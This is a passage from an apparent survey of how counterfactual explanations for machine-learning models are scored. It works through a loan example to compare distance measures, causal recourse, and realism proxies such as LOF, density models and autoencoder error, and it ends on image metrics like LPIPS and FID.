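If a clerk had typed 550 instead of 55, the range would become 508 and the standard deviation about 202, so even a huge raise would count as a small change. The MAD would still be 3. But the MAD is zero whenever more than half of the records share one value, as they might for the number of past bankruptcies, and the formula then divides by zero.

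Choices of distance and scaling vary. Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 distance divided by the MAD. In their law school experiment, this left the earlier grade average unchanged for all five students they list, whereas the unscaled L2 distance had pushed it to impossible values. Brughmans and colleagues scale by the range, as does *CEL*, and note that the What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, uses the standard deviation.

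The choice can reverse a ranking even when the applicant, the model and the two candidates stay the same. Suppose that the MAD of income in the lender's full records is 10. If the MAD of debts is 2, A is at distance 0.8 and B is at 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, so A is closer under L1. If the MAD of debts is 20, A is still at 0.8 but B is at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so B is closer. In the second case, cutting debts by 8 and leaving income alone would be closer still, at 0.4.

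Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same point with two competing lenders. One lender's data might make $5,000 of annual income equivalent to an extra year in the job, and the other's $10,000, so the two could explain the same refusal differently. Neither figure would reflect the applicant's own circumstances. Dividing by the spread makes a change count as small if people differ a lot on that feature, but differences between people are weak evidence about how easily one person can change. Ages vary widely among borrowers, for example, but no borrower can become younger. Choosing a scale therefore means judging which changes matter, even when the scale is a software default.

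The choice of distance also affects comparisons between generation methods. A method that minimised the first of the two scaled distances would return A, and a method that minimised the second would cut debts by 8. Each would score best if closeness were measured with the distance it minimised. Sokol and colleagues warn that results can be highly misleading when researchers use the same flawed distance to generate counterfactuals and to score them.

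### Categories and correlated features

Many features are categories, such as whether the applicant rents or owns a home, and subtracting one category from another makes no sense. Brughmans and colleagues use HEOM, the heterogeneous Euclidean overlap method, which gives every feature a distance between 0 and 1:

- for a category, 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ
- for a number, the size of the change divided by the feature's range

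They add up the results as in L1, despite the word "Euclidean". Gower's distance, another common choice, averages the same quantities instead of summing them, so it ranks candidates in the same order when the data is complete.

Both formulas treat any change of category as equal to the largest possible change in a number. If incomes in the data run from 20 to 100, moving from renting to owning counts as much as a raise of 80, and ten times as much as candidate A's raise of 8. All changes of category also count the same, so going from unemployed to employed part-time is as large a change as going from unemployed to chief executive. *CEL* makes a different choice, which is also defensible but not uniquely correct. It combines Euclidean distance for the numbers with the share of categorical features that changed, and weights each part by the number of features of that kind in the data.

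None of these formulas takes account of correlation. Suppose that people with higher incomes also tend to have larger debts. Raising income while cutting debts then goes against the usual pattern, and Mahalanobis distance charges extra for it:

d = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

Here δ is the list of changes and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to L2 with every change divided by its feature's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 for income and 10 for debts. With no correlation, B is closer, at a distance of 0.52 compared with 0.67 for A. With a correlation of 0.8, A is closer, at 1.11 compared with 1.16 for B. Both distances grow because both counterfactuals depart from the pattern of income and debts rising together. A raises income without raising debts,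 but B departs further from the pattern, so its distance grows more.

Mahalanobis distance therefore measures realism to a small extent, as well as closeness. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses a more general version that replaces Σ⁻¹ with a matrix the researcher chooses. In that paper, the matrix encodes how hard each feature is to change rather than how it varies across the population.

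### From distance to effort

A distance compares two rows of data, but the refused applicant cares about the money, time and trouble it takes to get from one row to the other. Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind explanations that point to a few features, including that the training data alone can put features on a common scale and that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. But "increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job.

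They also question the assumption that the rest of a person's life is irrelevant. An applicant who is moving to a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one just to give a lender a longer employment record. The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives only a yes or a no, and responds to an increase in any one feature by always moving in the same direction. A model might instead score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so that an applicant who stays longer than advised is refused again. A counterfactual that leads to a loan at a high interest rate may also be no help to someone who wants a low one.

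Some features cannot change at all. Researchers usually forbid the search from altering them or, as in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, give them very large weights. Forbidding changes can leave an applicant with no counterfactual, which lowers coverage. A large weight avoids this, but the search may still recommend the impossible change if it finds no closer counterfactual.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) explain in *Algorithmic Recourse* that dividing features into changeable and unchangeable is also too crude. (Algorithmic recourse is the process of getting an unfavourable automated decision reversed by changing one's circumstances.) They distinguish immutable features, such as race; features that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score; and actionable features, such as a bank balance. A rule that froze the credit score would wrongly exclude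 plans in which saving more improves it. Some features are actionable in only one direction, such as age, which can only increase.

Restrictions of this kind can affect some groups more than others. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Recourse for All* that the smallest change for members of one group may involve a feature that is immutable or very difficult to change. Counterfactuals for that group could then be as close as everyone else's and still be useless to its members.

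The difficulty of a change also differs from person to person. Under L1 in thousands of dollars, A, B and an $8,000 cut in debts are all at distance 8. But an applicant with a fixed salary might find it three times as hard to raise income by $1,000 as to cut debts by $1,000. Weighted for that difficulty, the distances are 24 for A, 16 for B and 8 for cutting debts alone. The order could be reversed for somebody who can easily work more hours but has no money left to repay debts. The time a change takes also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait.

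*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) illustrates how much this can matter. Its recommender uses estimates of how difficult each feature is to change, in an experiment where the true difficulties are known. Weighted by those true difficulties, the changes it recommended averaged 0.059, against 0.30 for an established method by Ustun, which came slightly nearer to the target prediction. However, the recommender's estimates were very accurate, and a lender that knew less about its applicants could expect a smaller advantage.

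### When one change causes another

All the distances so far treat each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who is advised to earn more, and does so by changing jobs, resets their length of employment to zero and may be refused again. An applicant who stays in the same job and waits for a raise gains on both features, so a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual may be enough.

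Karimi and colleagues generalize this argument. In their example, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The applicant's total is $200,000. If salary and balance are independent, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary:

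balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

From the current figures, the applicant's other savings must be 25,000 − 22,500 = $2,500. If a $10,000 raise brings the salary to $85,000 and the other savings stay the same, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A $10,000 raise is therefore enough, whereas the first calculation required $25,000.

This also separates distance from cost. Karimi and colleagues count only deliberate changes as costs, each divided by the feature's range. On that scale, putting another $5,000 in the bank costs about twice as much as the $10,000 raise. But the raise also adds $3,000 to savings without separate effort. Distance includes that change, so the raise leads to a profile farther from the original than the $5,000 deposit does. A search for the nearest counterfactual would therefore choose the deposit, even though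 the raise has the lower cost.

They propose searching over actions instead of end points, and choosing the action that takes the least effort among those whose full consequences produce the desired prediction. They prove that this never takes more effort than acting directly on the nearest counterfactual, provided that the causal model is correct. The proof is simple because the new search includes that direct action among its options.

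Causal effects can also make a counterfactual fail. Karimi and colleagues show that changing only the features that differ in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce it only if those features do not affect any others. Suppose that in the invented loan example people borrow an extra $200 for every extra $1,000 they earn. An applicant who follows candidate A and raises income to 40 will have debts of 11.6, a difference of 28.4, and the lender will refuse. The applicant needs either a raise of 10 or to keep debts at 10 by refusing to borrow more, an effort that every formula in the table above counts as zero.

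For one 32-year-old man in the German Credit loan records, the nearest counterfactual amounted to waiting six years. The causal method instead advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people the model had classed as risky, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method's advice for one type of model and 65% more for another. These figures depend on a causal diagram that Karimi and colleagues assumed and on equations they fitted by linear regression. They show how much effort a lender could spare its applicants if it had the right causal model, which is a demanding requirement.

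### If nobody knows the causes or the costs

The practical argument for plain distances is that lenders do not have the causal information needed to improve on them. Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is "rarely known". *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, published six years later, still takes the model as given and leaves uncertainty about it to future work.

But using a plain distance also means making a causal assumption, either that no feature affects another or that people can hold the rest of their lives fixed without effort. Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose. Wachter and colleagues defended assuming independence for people who want to check their records for mistakes. This is sensible, because correcting a mistyped income does not change anyone's bank balance. The assumption is much harder to defend when the explanation is used as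 advice, because changing an applicant's actual income can also change their balance.

Partial causal knowledge is sometimes enough, as it was for König and colleagues' group estimates. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another method, which uses only the causal graph (a diagram of which features affect which) to find actions that work with high probability. Guaranteeing that an action works would require the full causal model.

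Even the causal graph is often uncertain, because several graphs fit the same data equally well. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mortgage applicant. The data don't determine whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the least demanding action under each graph leads to a refusal under the other. A slightly more demanding action, which sets both savings and debt, works under both.

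Li and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,000 simulated people with 20 features each. When they required an action to work under every graph that fitted the data, they found one for 341 people, and it succeeded for 251 of them (74%). When they allowed the action to fail under some of the graphs, they found one for 436 people, but it succeeded for only 184 (42%). The looser rule lost at least 67 people an action that would have worked. So a lender can give useful advice without knowing the exact graph, but the stricter rule leaves most people with no advice, and the advice still fails for about a quarter of those who get it. Li and colleagues also assume that the set of possible graphs is known, but in practice someone would have to estimate it.

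It is easier to find out how difficult each change is for a particular person, because the lender can ask. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) suggest that before generating advice, a lender should have people mark the features they cannot change, and perhaps also rank the others or score them by difficulty. The scores become weights in a sum like the one for the applicant with the fixed salary. In their experiments, ruling out features substantially reduced validity and realism, because fewer routes to approval remained. Weights reduced them less, but the method still sometimes recommended changes to the features that people least wanted to change. Including personal limits also revealed differences between social groups that had not been visible when one formula measured difficulty for everyone.

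Barocas and colleagues doubt that people, when asked, can state every constraint that bears on their choices. They also point out that a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to tailor its advice properly, which would be a serious loss of privacy. The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals and let applicants judge in private which is easiest for them. But each additional counterfactual reveals more of the model, which lenders may want to keep secret. In the invented example, anyone who knew that the decision boundary was straight could work out the whole boundary from two counterfactuals, candidate A and the cut of 8 in debts.

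## How is realism measured?

Running the lender's model shows whether candidate A is valid, and a distance formula gives A's distance from the original applicant. No comparable check shows whether a person with an income of 40 and debts of 10 could exist, because the lender's files cover only past applicants, and most people who could apply never have.

Researchers therefore use proxies for realism, which measure how well a counterfactual fits the data they have. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) lists three kinds, and an online catalogue from the German research centre DFKI adds several more. They all rest on the assumption that realistic inputs are the ones that resemble the data. This assumption can fail, because an impossible input can closely resemble real ones, and a real person can be unlike anyone in the data.

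### Distance to real cases

The simplest proxy is the average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Kinjo writes it as

Plu(x′) = (1/q) · Σ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the q nearest training points and a lower score is better.

In the loan example, realism can be measured by the average L1 distance to the three nearest approved applicants. For A, these are (42, 11), (45, 12) and (48, 14), at distances of 3, 7 and 12, so A scores 7.3. B has the same three neighbours at distances of 11, 15 and 20, so it scores 15.3.

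C is a copy of a past applicant, so its score depends on whether that applicant's own record counts as a neighbour. If it does, the distances are 0, 9 and 9, and C scores 6.0, the best of the three candidates. If it doesn't, the distances are 9, 9 and 10, and C scores 9.3. C is then rated less realistic than A, which is invented, even though C is the only real person among the candidates. Excluding the record makes the score measure how typical C is, and real people can be untypical. Including it automatically favours any generation method that returns real cases.

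Researchers also have to decide whose records to search. Suppose the lender's files also contain three refused applicants, at (30, 8), (33, 11) and (38, 14). If neighbours can come from either group, A scores 5.3, B scores 8.7 and C still scores 6.0 with its own record included. A now beats C under either rule. B improves the most, but only because refused applicants surround it.

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, argue that a counterfactual should resemble the target class in particular. In their example, the owner of a house valued below £500,000 wants to know what would raise the valuation above that figure, and the counterfactual only adds bedrooms. The altered house is still fairly close to houses in general, but it doesn't look like those worth more than £500,000 because its floor area is typical of a cheaper house.

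Average distances are hard to compare across data sets because they depend on how each feature is scaled, as closeness does, and because a larger data set will usually contain nearer neighbours. They are also poor at detecting impossible combinations of features. If a distance adds up differences feature by feature, a pregnant man may differ from a real patient in only one feature.

*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) uses this example to argue for explicit rules. Its method penalizes a candidate that changes one feature without changing the others that normally change with it, or that falls in a forbidden region, such as "man" together with "pregnant". The rules catch errors that a distance measure would miss, but only if an expert knows them and writes them down or an algorithm can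 learn them from data.

### Allowing for sparse regions

A gap of 9 between two applicants is large where records are crowded together and ordinary where they are thinly spread. Laugel and colleagues therefore use a relative distance. Let a₀ be the counterfactual's nearest neighbour among the correctly classified training examples of its class, and a₁ the nearest neighbour of a₀ in that same group. Then

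P(x′) = d(x′, a₀) / d(a₀, a₁)

A score of 1 means the counterfactual is as far from a₀ as a₀ is from its own neighbour. In the loan example, (42, 11) is 4 away from (45, 12), so A scores 3/4 = 0.75 and B scores 11/4 = 2.75. Laugel and colleagues compared two generation methods on one input from a data set of iris flowers, and the counterfactuals scored 0.82 and 12.98. For the second method, 86.7% of the scores on the test set were between 0 and 3, but some were around 14, so an average would have hidden the bad cases.

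This ratio is weak because it depends on a single real case. The approved applicant at (55, 12) has nobody closer than 9, so an invented applicant at (64, 12) scores 1.0. Yet the invented applicant's average distance to the three nearest approved applicants is 15.0, about as bad as B's. The ratio is also undefined if a₀ has an exact duplicate in the data, because the denominator is then zero.

The local outlier factor, or LOF, uses more neighbours. Laugel and colleagues describe their ratio as the special case with one neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

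1. For each of the k nearest neighbours z of a point x, take the distance from x to z, or the distance from z to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. This is the reachability distance.
2. Average these distances and take the reciprocal to get the local density, lrd(x).
3. Divide each neighbour's local density by that of x, and average the results:

LOFₖ(x) = (1/k) · Σ lrd(z) / lrd(x)

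According to *ElliCE* (2026), an LOF near 1 means that the point's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions, a higher value means it is sparser, and a value below 1 means it is denser. With k = 2 and only the approved applicants as reference data, A's average reachability distance is 8 and each of its neighbours' is 7, so A's LOF is 8/7, or 1.14. B's is 13/7, or 1.86. C's, with its own record included, is also 1.14. Plain distance separates A from C, but LOF doesn't, because C's neighbours are themselves spread out.

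Some researchers use LOF as a pass-or-fail test. *ACE* (2025) uses the scikit-learn library, which reports LOF with a minus sign, and keeps only candidates that score above −1.5. That would keep A and C and reject B. Bilkhoo and colleagues also reduce LOF to +1 or −1. A pass-or-fail result is easy to report, but it doesn't distinguish a LOF of 1.6 from a LOF of 60.

LOF also depends on which points it is calculated from. *FCx* (2026) calculates it from the counterfactuals themselves, and uses it both to generate and to score them. A method that moved every applicant into the same impossible region could then score well, because each counterfactual would have plenty of neighbours.

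LOF values can become extremely large even with real reference data. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) reports an average LOF of about 65 million for its method on HELOC, the home-equity credit data. Duplicate records are a likely cause. If several records are identical, the distances between them are zero and their local density is infinite, or enormous if the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. A few counterfactuals near such a cluster would distort the average, so a median would be more informative.

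### Neighbours of the right class

Two other proxies are based on the classes of the data points around the counterfactual. The simpler one is the share of the counterfactual's nearest neighbours that belong to the target class.

The other is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, invented to judge whether to believe a classifier's prediction:

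trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Before measuring these distances, they remove a chosen fraction of the examples in each class, starting with those in the sparsest regions, which may be outliers. Liedeker and colleagues apply the score to counterfactuals, using the mean L1 distance to the three nearest neighbours in each class. A higher score is better.

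The table applies both proxies to the loan example without removing any outliers. Candidate D is a new invented applicant with an income of 200 and debts of 12.

| Candidate | Mean distance to the three nearest approved | Approved share of the three nearest | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40, 10) | 7.3 | 67% | 1.2 |
| B (36, 6) | 15.3 | 0% | 0.6 |
| C (55, 12), own record included | 6.0 | 100% | 3.9 |
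| D (200, 12) | 151 | 100% | 1.1 |

The last two columns add the useful fact that the people most like B were refused. But they are misleading about D, because a counterfactual can be much nearer to one class than to the other while being far from both. D earns more than three times as much as anyone in the files. D's three nearest neighbours are still all approved applicants, because everyone in that direction was approved, and D's trust score is almost the same as A's.

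This is not a problem for the trust score's original purpose, since D should surely get a loan. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. They also found that the score was less reliable when the data had many features. Measuring realism requires a plain distance alongside the trust score.

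### Estimated density

Instead of comparing a counterfactual with individual records, researchers can fit a statistical model of the whole population and calculate how densely people are spread around that point. Wielopolski and colleagues build on a formulation by Artelt and Hammer, which looks for the closest x′ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x′) = y′ and p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

Here p(x′ | y′) is the estimated density of the target class at x′, and δ is a threshold.

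One way to estimate the density is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each training example and adds the bumps together. *PAR* (2026) notes that this scales poorly to data with many features and handles categories badly. It also criticizes the geometric shortcut of accepting any point inside the region enclosed by the real examples. That region can contain large gaps with no real examples in them.

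Wielopolski and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a model that learns a chain of reversible functions f₁ to f_K which turn simple bell-shaped noise z into data x. Because each step is reversible, the density of any x can be calculated exactly under the model:

log p(x | y) = log p(z) − Σ log |det(∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁)|

The first term is the density of the noise value that corresponds to x. The second corrects for how much each step stretches or squeezes the space, since spreading points apart lowers their density. For example, with a single feature and the function x = 45 + 5z, the density at x is the density at z divided by 5.

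Wielopolski and colleagues then add a penalty to the search, max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0), which disappears once the counterfactual's density reaches the threshold δ. With logistic regression as the explained model, at least 99% of their counterfactuals met this condition on each of seven data sets. On HELOC, none of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method did. But the comparison favours the method designed to meet the condition. The threshold is also strict, because δ is the median density of the training data, so about half of the real cases would fail. A baseline that assembles its counterfactuals from the feature values of real cases met the condition for only 54% of the HELOC inputs. A counterfactual must therefore be at least as typical as the median real case, although realism only requires that it could occur.

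*CEL* also uses a flow, but reports the log density itself, without a threshold. It fits the flow to the classes that the explained model predicts, so an approved applicant counts as realistic if they resemble the people this model approves, whether or not those people would repay.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect density model can't identify which points are outliers, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the true density of incomes is 0.020 per thousand dollars at $40,000 and 0.010 at $100,000. The lower income looks more realistic. If the lender recorded the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars instead, the densities would be 0.020 × 40 = 0.8 and 0.010 × 100 = 1.0. The higher income would then look more realistic, even though the people are the same and no information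 has been lost.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change to the features can give every point any density, including the same density everywhere. They conclude that density-based tests need explicit assumptions about the data. Anyone who scores realism by density already makes such assumptions by choosing the features and their scale.

A high density can also be misleading. If HELOC's 23 features were independent and bell-shaped, the densest point would be a person exactly average on all 23, and almost nobody is. Most people would be about √23, or 4.8, standard deviations away, where the density is far lower. A counterfactual could therefore have a higher density than nearly every real person and still be a strange case. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, gives this as the reason normalizing flows can assign higher likelihoods to foreign data than to their training data.

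One response is to test for typicality, accepting points whose log density is near the average for real data rather than as high as possible. This test rejects the perfectly average person, whose density is too high, but Le Lan and Dinh show that it also depends on how the data are represented.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. One trained on real data should rebuild similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so researchers use the reconstruction error, ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖², as a proxy for realism.

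The error means little without a reference value. Ezzeddine and colleagues compare the error on counterfactuals with the error on the training set. The training-set error was 0.822 for a data set on Alzheimer's disease, 0.382 for the Adult census data and 0.15 for a third data set. An error of 0.38 would therefore be normal for the Adult data but about two and a half times the usual level for the third data set.

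An autoencoder trained on all the data also has the problem of the house with extra bedrooms, since it doesn't check whether the input looks like the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore train separate autoencoders for different classes and define two scores:

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_t(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_o(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_t(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

The autoencoder AE_t is trained only on the target class, AE_o only on the original class, and AE on all classes. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both scores. IM1 is low if AE_t reconstructs the counterfactual better than AE_o does, and IM2 is low if AE_t and AE produce similar reconstructions.

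In one of their examples, a method changed a handwritten 5 into a supposed 3 that still looked like a 5. The result had an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A second counterfactual, which turned a 5 into a recognisable 6, scored 1.04 and 0.12. Its IM1 is still above 1 because the autoencoder for fives rebuilt it slightly better than the one for sixes. All six versions of the search they tested on the digits had average IM1 scores above 1. IM1 is therefore more useful for ranking methods on the same data than as a test with a pass mark of 1.

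Van Looveren and Klaise also tested the scores on a table of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours. They compared a plain search with one that pulls the counterfactual towards a nearby member of the target class. The pull reduced the average IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94 and the average IM2 from 0.765 to 0.147. It also made the counterfactuals less sparse, which is sensible because some of the measurements are related. For example, the data include both the average and the worst radius of the nuclei, and when one rises the other normally should too.

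Both formulas can give good scores to strange inputs. IM1 is a ratio of two errors, so it is about 1 whether both errors are 0.1 or both are 50, even though neither autoencoder can rebuild the input when the errors are 50. Hvilshøj and colleagues cite a recommendation to report the numerator and denominator separately, which would reveal this. They add that some classes are easier to rebuild than others, which lowers IM1 whenever one of them is the target. They also say they know of no shared autoencoders for the score. Researchers who train their own get figures that may not be comparable with anyone else's.

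A weakness of IM2 is that it compares two reconstructions only with each other, not with the counterfactual, which appears in the formula only through its overall size. If both autoencoders turned an impossible applicant into the same ordinary one, IM2 would be zero. IM1 and IM2 can also disagree. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows examples in which the visibly less realistic counterfactual had the worse IM2 but the better IM1.

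### A path back to real examples

A classifier assigns a decision to every possible input, including those in regions where it had no training data. This sometimes creates a small pocket of "approve" surrounded by "refuse", with no approved applicant inside it. A counterfactual in that pocket is valid and may be near real data, but no real case supports the decision.

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose testing whether a counterfactual is justified, meaning that a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. A computer can't check every point on a continuous path, so the test uses a chain of points in which each is less than a small distance ε from the next and the model assigns them all the same class.

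To estimate how common the problem is, they sampled many points around each input, out to the nearest real example of another class, and linked the points that the model assigned to that class into chains. Across five combinations of data set and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from criminal recidivism data, where on average 26.6% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

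They then tried three generation methods on the inputs at greatest risk, where more than a quarter of the surrounding counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results ranged from 63% to 100%. Because they selected these inputs for being difficult, the 63% does not estimate how methods perform on ordinary inputs.

Justification is a weaker requirement than realism. The invented lender's boundary is a straight line, so a straight path joins any two approved points without crossing it. Candidate D is therefore justified, and so is an applicant with an income of 29 and debts of −1. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, which also draws a straight boundary, never produces unjustified counterfactuals. The test finds accidents of a complicated model and has to be combined with a measure of distance or density. (Somebody auditing the model might want to see precisely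 those accidents.)

### Uncertainty as a test of realism

If a model has seen few cases like a counterfactual, its prediction for that counterfactual should be uncertain. Sokol and colleagues use this idea to replace several proxies with two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and they use it to measure plausibility. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlapping classes, so more data would not reduce it, and they use it to measure connectedness, which resembles justification.

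To separate the two, they train a group of models, h₁ to h_z, and calculate entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

If two models each give an applicant a 50% chance of approval, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it is aleatoric and none is epistemic, because the two predictions are the same. If one model instead gives 100% and the other 0%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each prediction is now certain on its own, so the aleatoric part is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from the disagreement between the models, which is the sign of an unfamiliar input.

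This approach doesn't need a separate model of the population, but it works only if the models disagree where data are missing. Sokol and colleagues point out that linear models become more confident the farther a point is from the boundary, even where there are no data. Linear models trained on the lender's files would probably all approve candidate D with great confidence, so D would look realistic. More flexible models are less certain in regions without data, so the same applicant's measured realism depends on the type of model.

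Bilkhoo and colleagues ran into a similar problem with conformal prediction, the technique behind their strict validity test. Ordinary conformal prediction's guarantee that the set of labels contains the true one holds for new cases drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. A search instead selects the closest input that passes the test, and in their illustration that input was in an area with no data.

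They solve this by setting the standard separately for each candidate, using only held-out cases within a distance h of it. The calculation adds one imaginary case with an infinitely bad score. With n real cases nearby, the imaginary one makes up 1/(n + 1) of the total, and a candidate can pass only if this share is at most the permitted error rate α. At an error rate of 10%, a candidate needs at least nine real cases nearby, and at 2%, the rate in their illustration, it needs at least 49. With fewer, the set contains every label and the method rejects the candidate.

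A rule about uncertainty in effect requires a minimum number of neighbours. This keeps counterfactuals away from empty regions without a separate density model. But it also rules out real people who have few others like them, especially because a nearby case must match the candidate exactly on some or all of the categories.

### Realistic compared with whom?

All of these proxies depend on a set of records, and they work poorly for people who are rare in those records. Filtering out the sparsest examples, as Jiang and colleagues do, may remove a typing error or a real applicant with an unusual career, and a density threshold doesn't distinguish between the two either.

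The problem is more serious if the rare people belong to the same group. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that if a model uses ethnicity, density may be higher for the ethnic majority, which leads to worse explanations for minorities. Suppose 5% of approved applicants belong to a minority and incomes follow the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups. At any given income, the minority's density is one-nineteenth of the majority's. If the threshold is the median density, every minority applicant falls below it, even one with an average income. A search could get above the threshold by changing the applicant's ethnicity. If the lender forbids that change, the search finds nothing, and the minority's coverage falls to zero.

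Estimating the density within each group removes this penalty, but leaves few records for estimating a minority group's density. It also doesn't correct for bias in the old decisions. Suppose the lender's staff used to approve people from one district only when their incomes were exceptionally high. A modest raise might now be enough for the current model to approve an applicant from that district, but the result would look unrealistic because the applicant's income would still be far below that of everyone previously approved there. Using all the records instead of only the approved ones would help, but it brings back the problem of the house with extra bedrooms.

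More data about other people can't show what is realistic for one person. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* makes this point about density constraints, which help to verify only that a counterfactual "could be some observed person". Candidate C could be such a person, but an applicant who earns 32 may have no way of becoming C.

*FACE* (2019) tries to account for the starting point by looking for a path from the original applicant to the counterfactual that stays in dense regions. Laugel and colleagues' path instead runs from the counterfactual to any suitable real example. Under *FACE*, two equally typical counterfactuals can receive different scores, because only one may be reachable in small, common steps. This is closer to what an applicant needs to know, but the real cases along a dense path are different people, and the data do not show that any of them moved from one point to the next.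 Testing whether people make such moves would require records that follow the same people over time.

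## How are images and text scored?

The features in a lender's files have names, so anyone can say what changed between an applicant and a counterfactual. Changes to images and text are harder to describe this way, because a single pixel means nothing without its neighbours and a single word often means little on its own. Researchers therefore compare images and texts mostly through neural networks built for other purposes, and the scores depend on which differences those networks detect.

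### Why pixel distance fails

Here are two invented edits to a 256 × 256 pixel greyscale photograph of a face, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Edit | L1 | L2 | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 1/255 | 257 | 1 | no difference |
| 900 pixels around the mouth change by 0.5 | 450 | 15 | a smile |

The invisible edit is smaller by both distances, and adversarial examples typically consist of this kind of faint noise. Large distances can be just as misleading. Moving a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1. The L1 distance is then 65,536, although the picture looks the same.

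Hvilshøj and colleagues show a handwritten 7 and two counterfactuals meant to turn it into a 9. The sum of the L1 and L2 distances is about ten times smaller for the counterfactual that still looks like a 7 than for the one that looks like a 9.

The usual replacement is Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. Despite its name it is a distance, so lower means closer. It feeds both images into a network already trained to recognise objects, and compares the network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for each part of the picture:

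LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖²

Here aₗₚ is the list of activations in layer l at position p for the original, scaled to length 1, and a′ₗₚ is the same list for the counterfactual. Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer. The LPIPS weights wₗ determine how much each activation counts, and were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes, so a new smile changes activations in several layers.

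LPIPS matches human perception better than pixel distance does, but it doesn't account for which changes matter for the decision. In *Counter-DECEIVR*, Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) study counterfactuals for deepfake detectors, which classify a face as real or manipulated. They point out that a small but decisive edit hardly affects LPIPS, while a large and irrelevant one affects it a lot, so changing the background could raise the score more than changing the smile.

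### Comparing two sets of images

For realism, most image papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which researchers originally used to evaluate image generators. It passes every image in two sets through a network called Inception V3 and records a list of features for each. It then summarises each set by the mean of its features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, and compares the summaries:

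FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

Set 1 usually contains the originals and set 2 their counterfactuals. The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better, and identical sets score 0.

With only one feature, the FID formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. This version shows why FID can't judge a single counterfactual. Suppose the originals have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A single image has no spread, so s₂ is 0 and the second term is always 4. An image with a value of 5 scores 4, and a genuine photograph from the original set with a value of 7 scores 8. These scores measure how far one image is from matching a varied collection, not whether it looks real.

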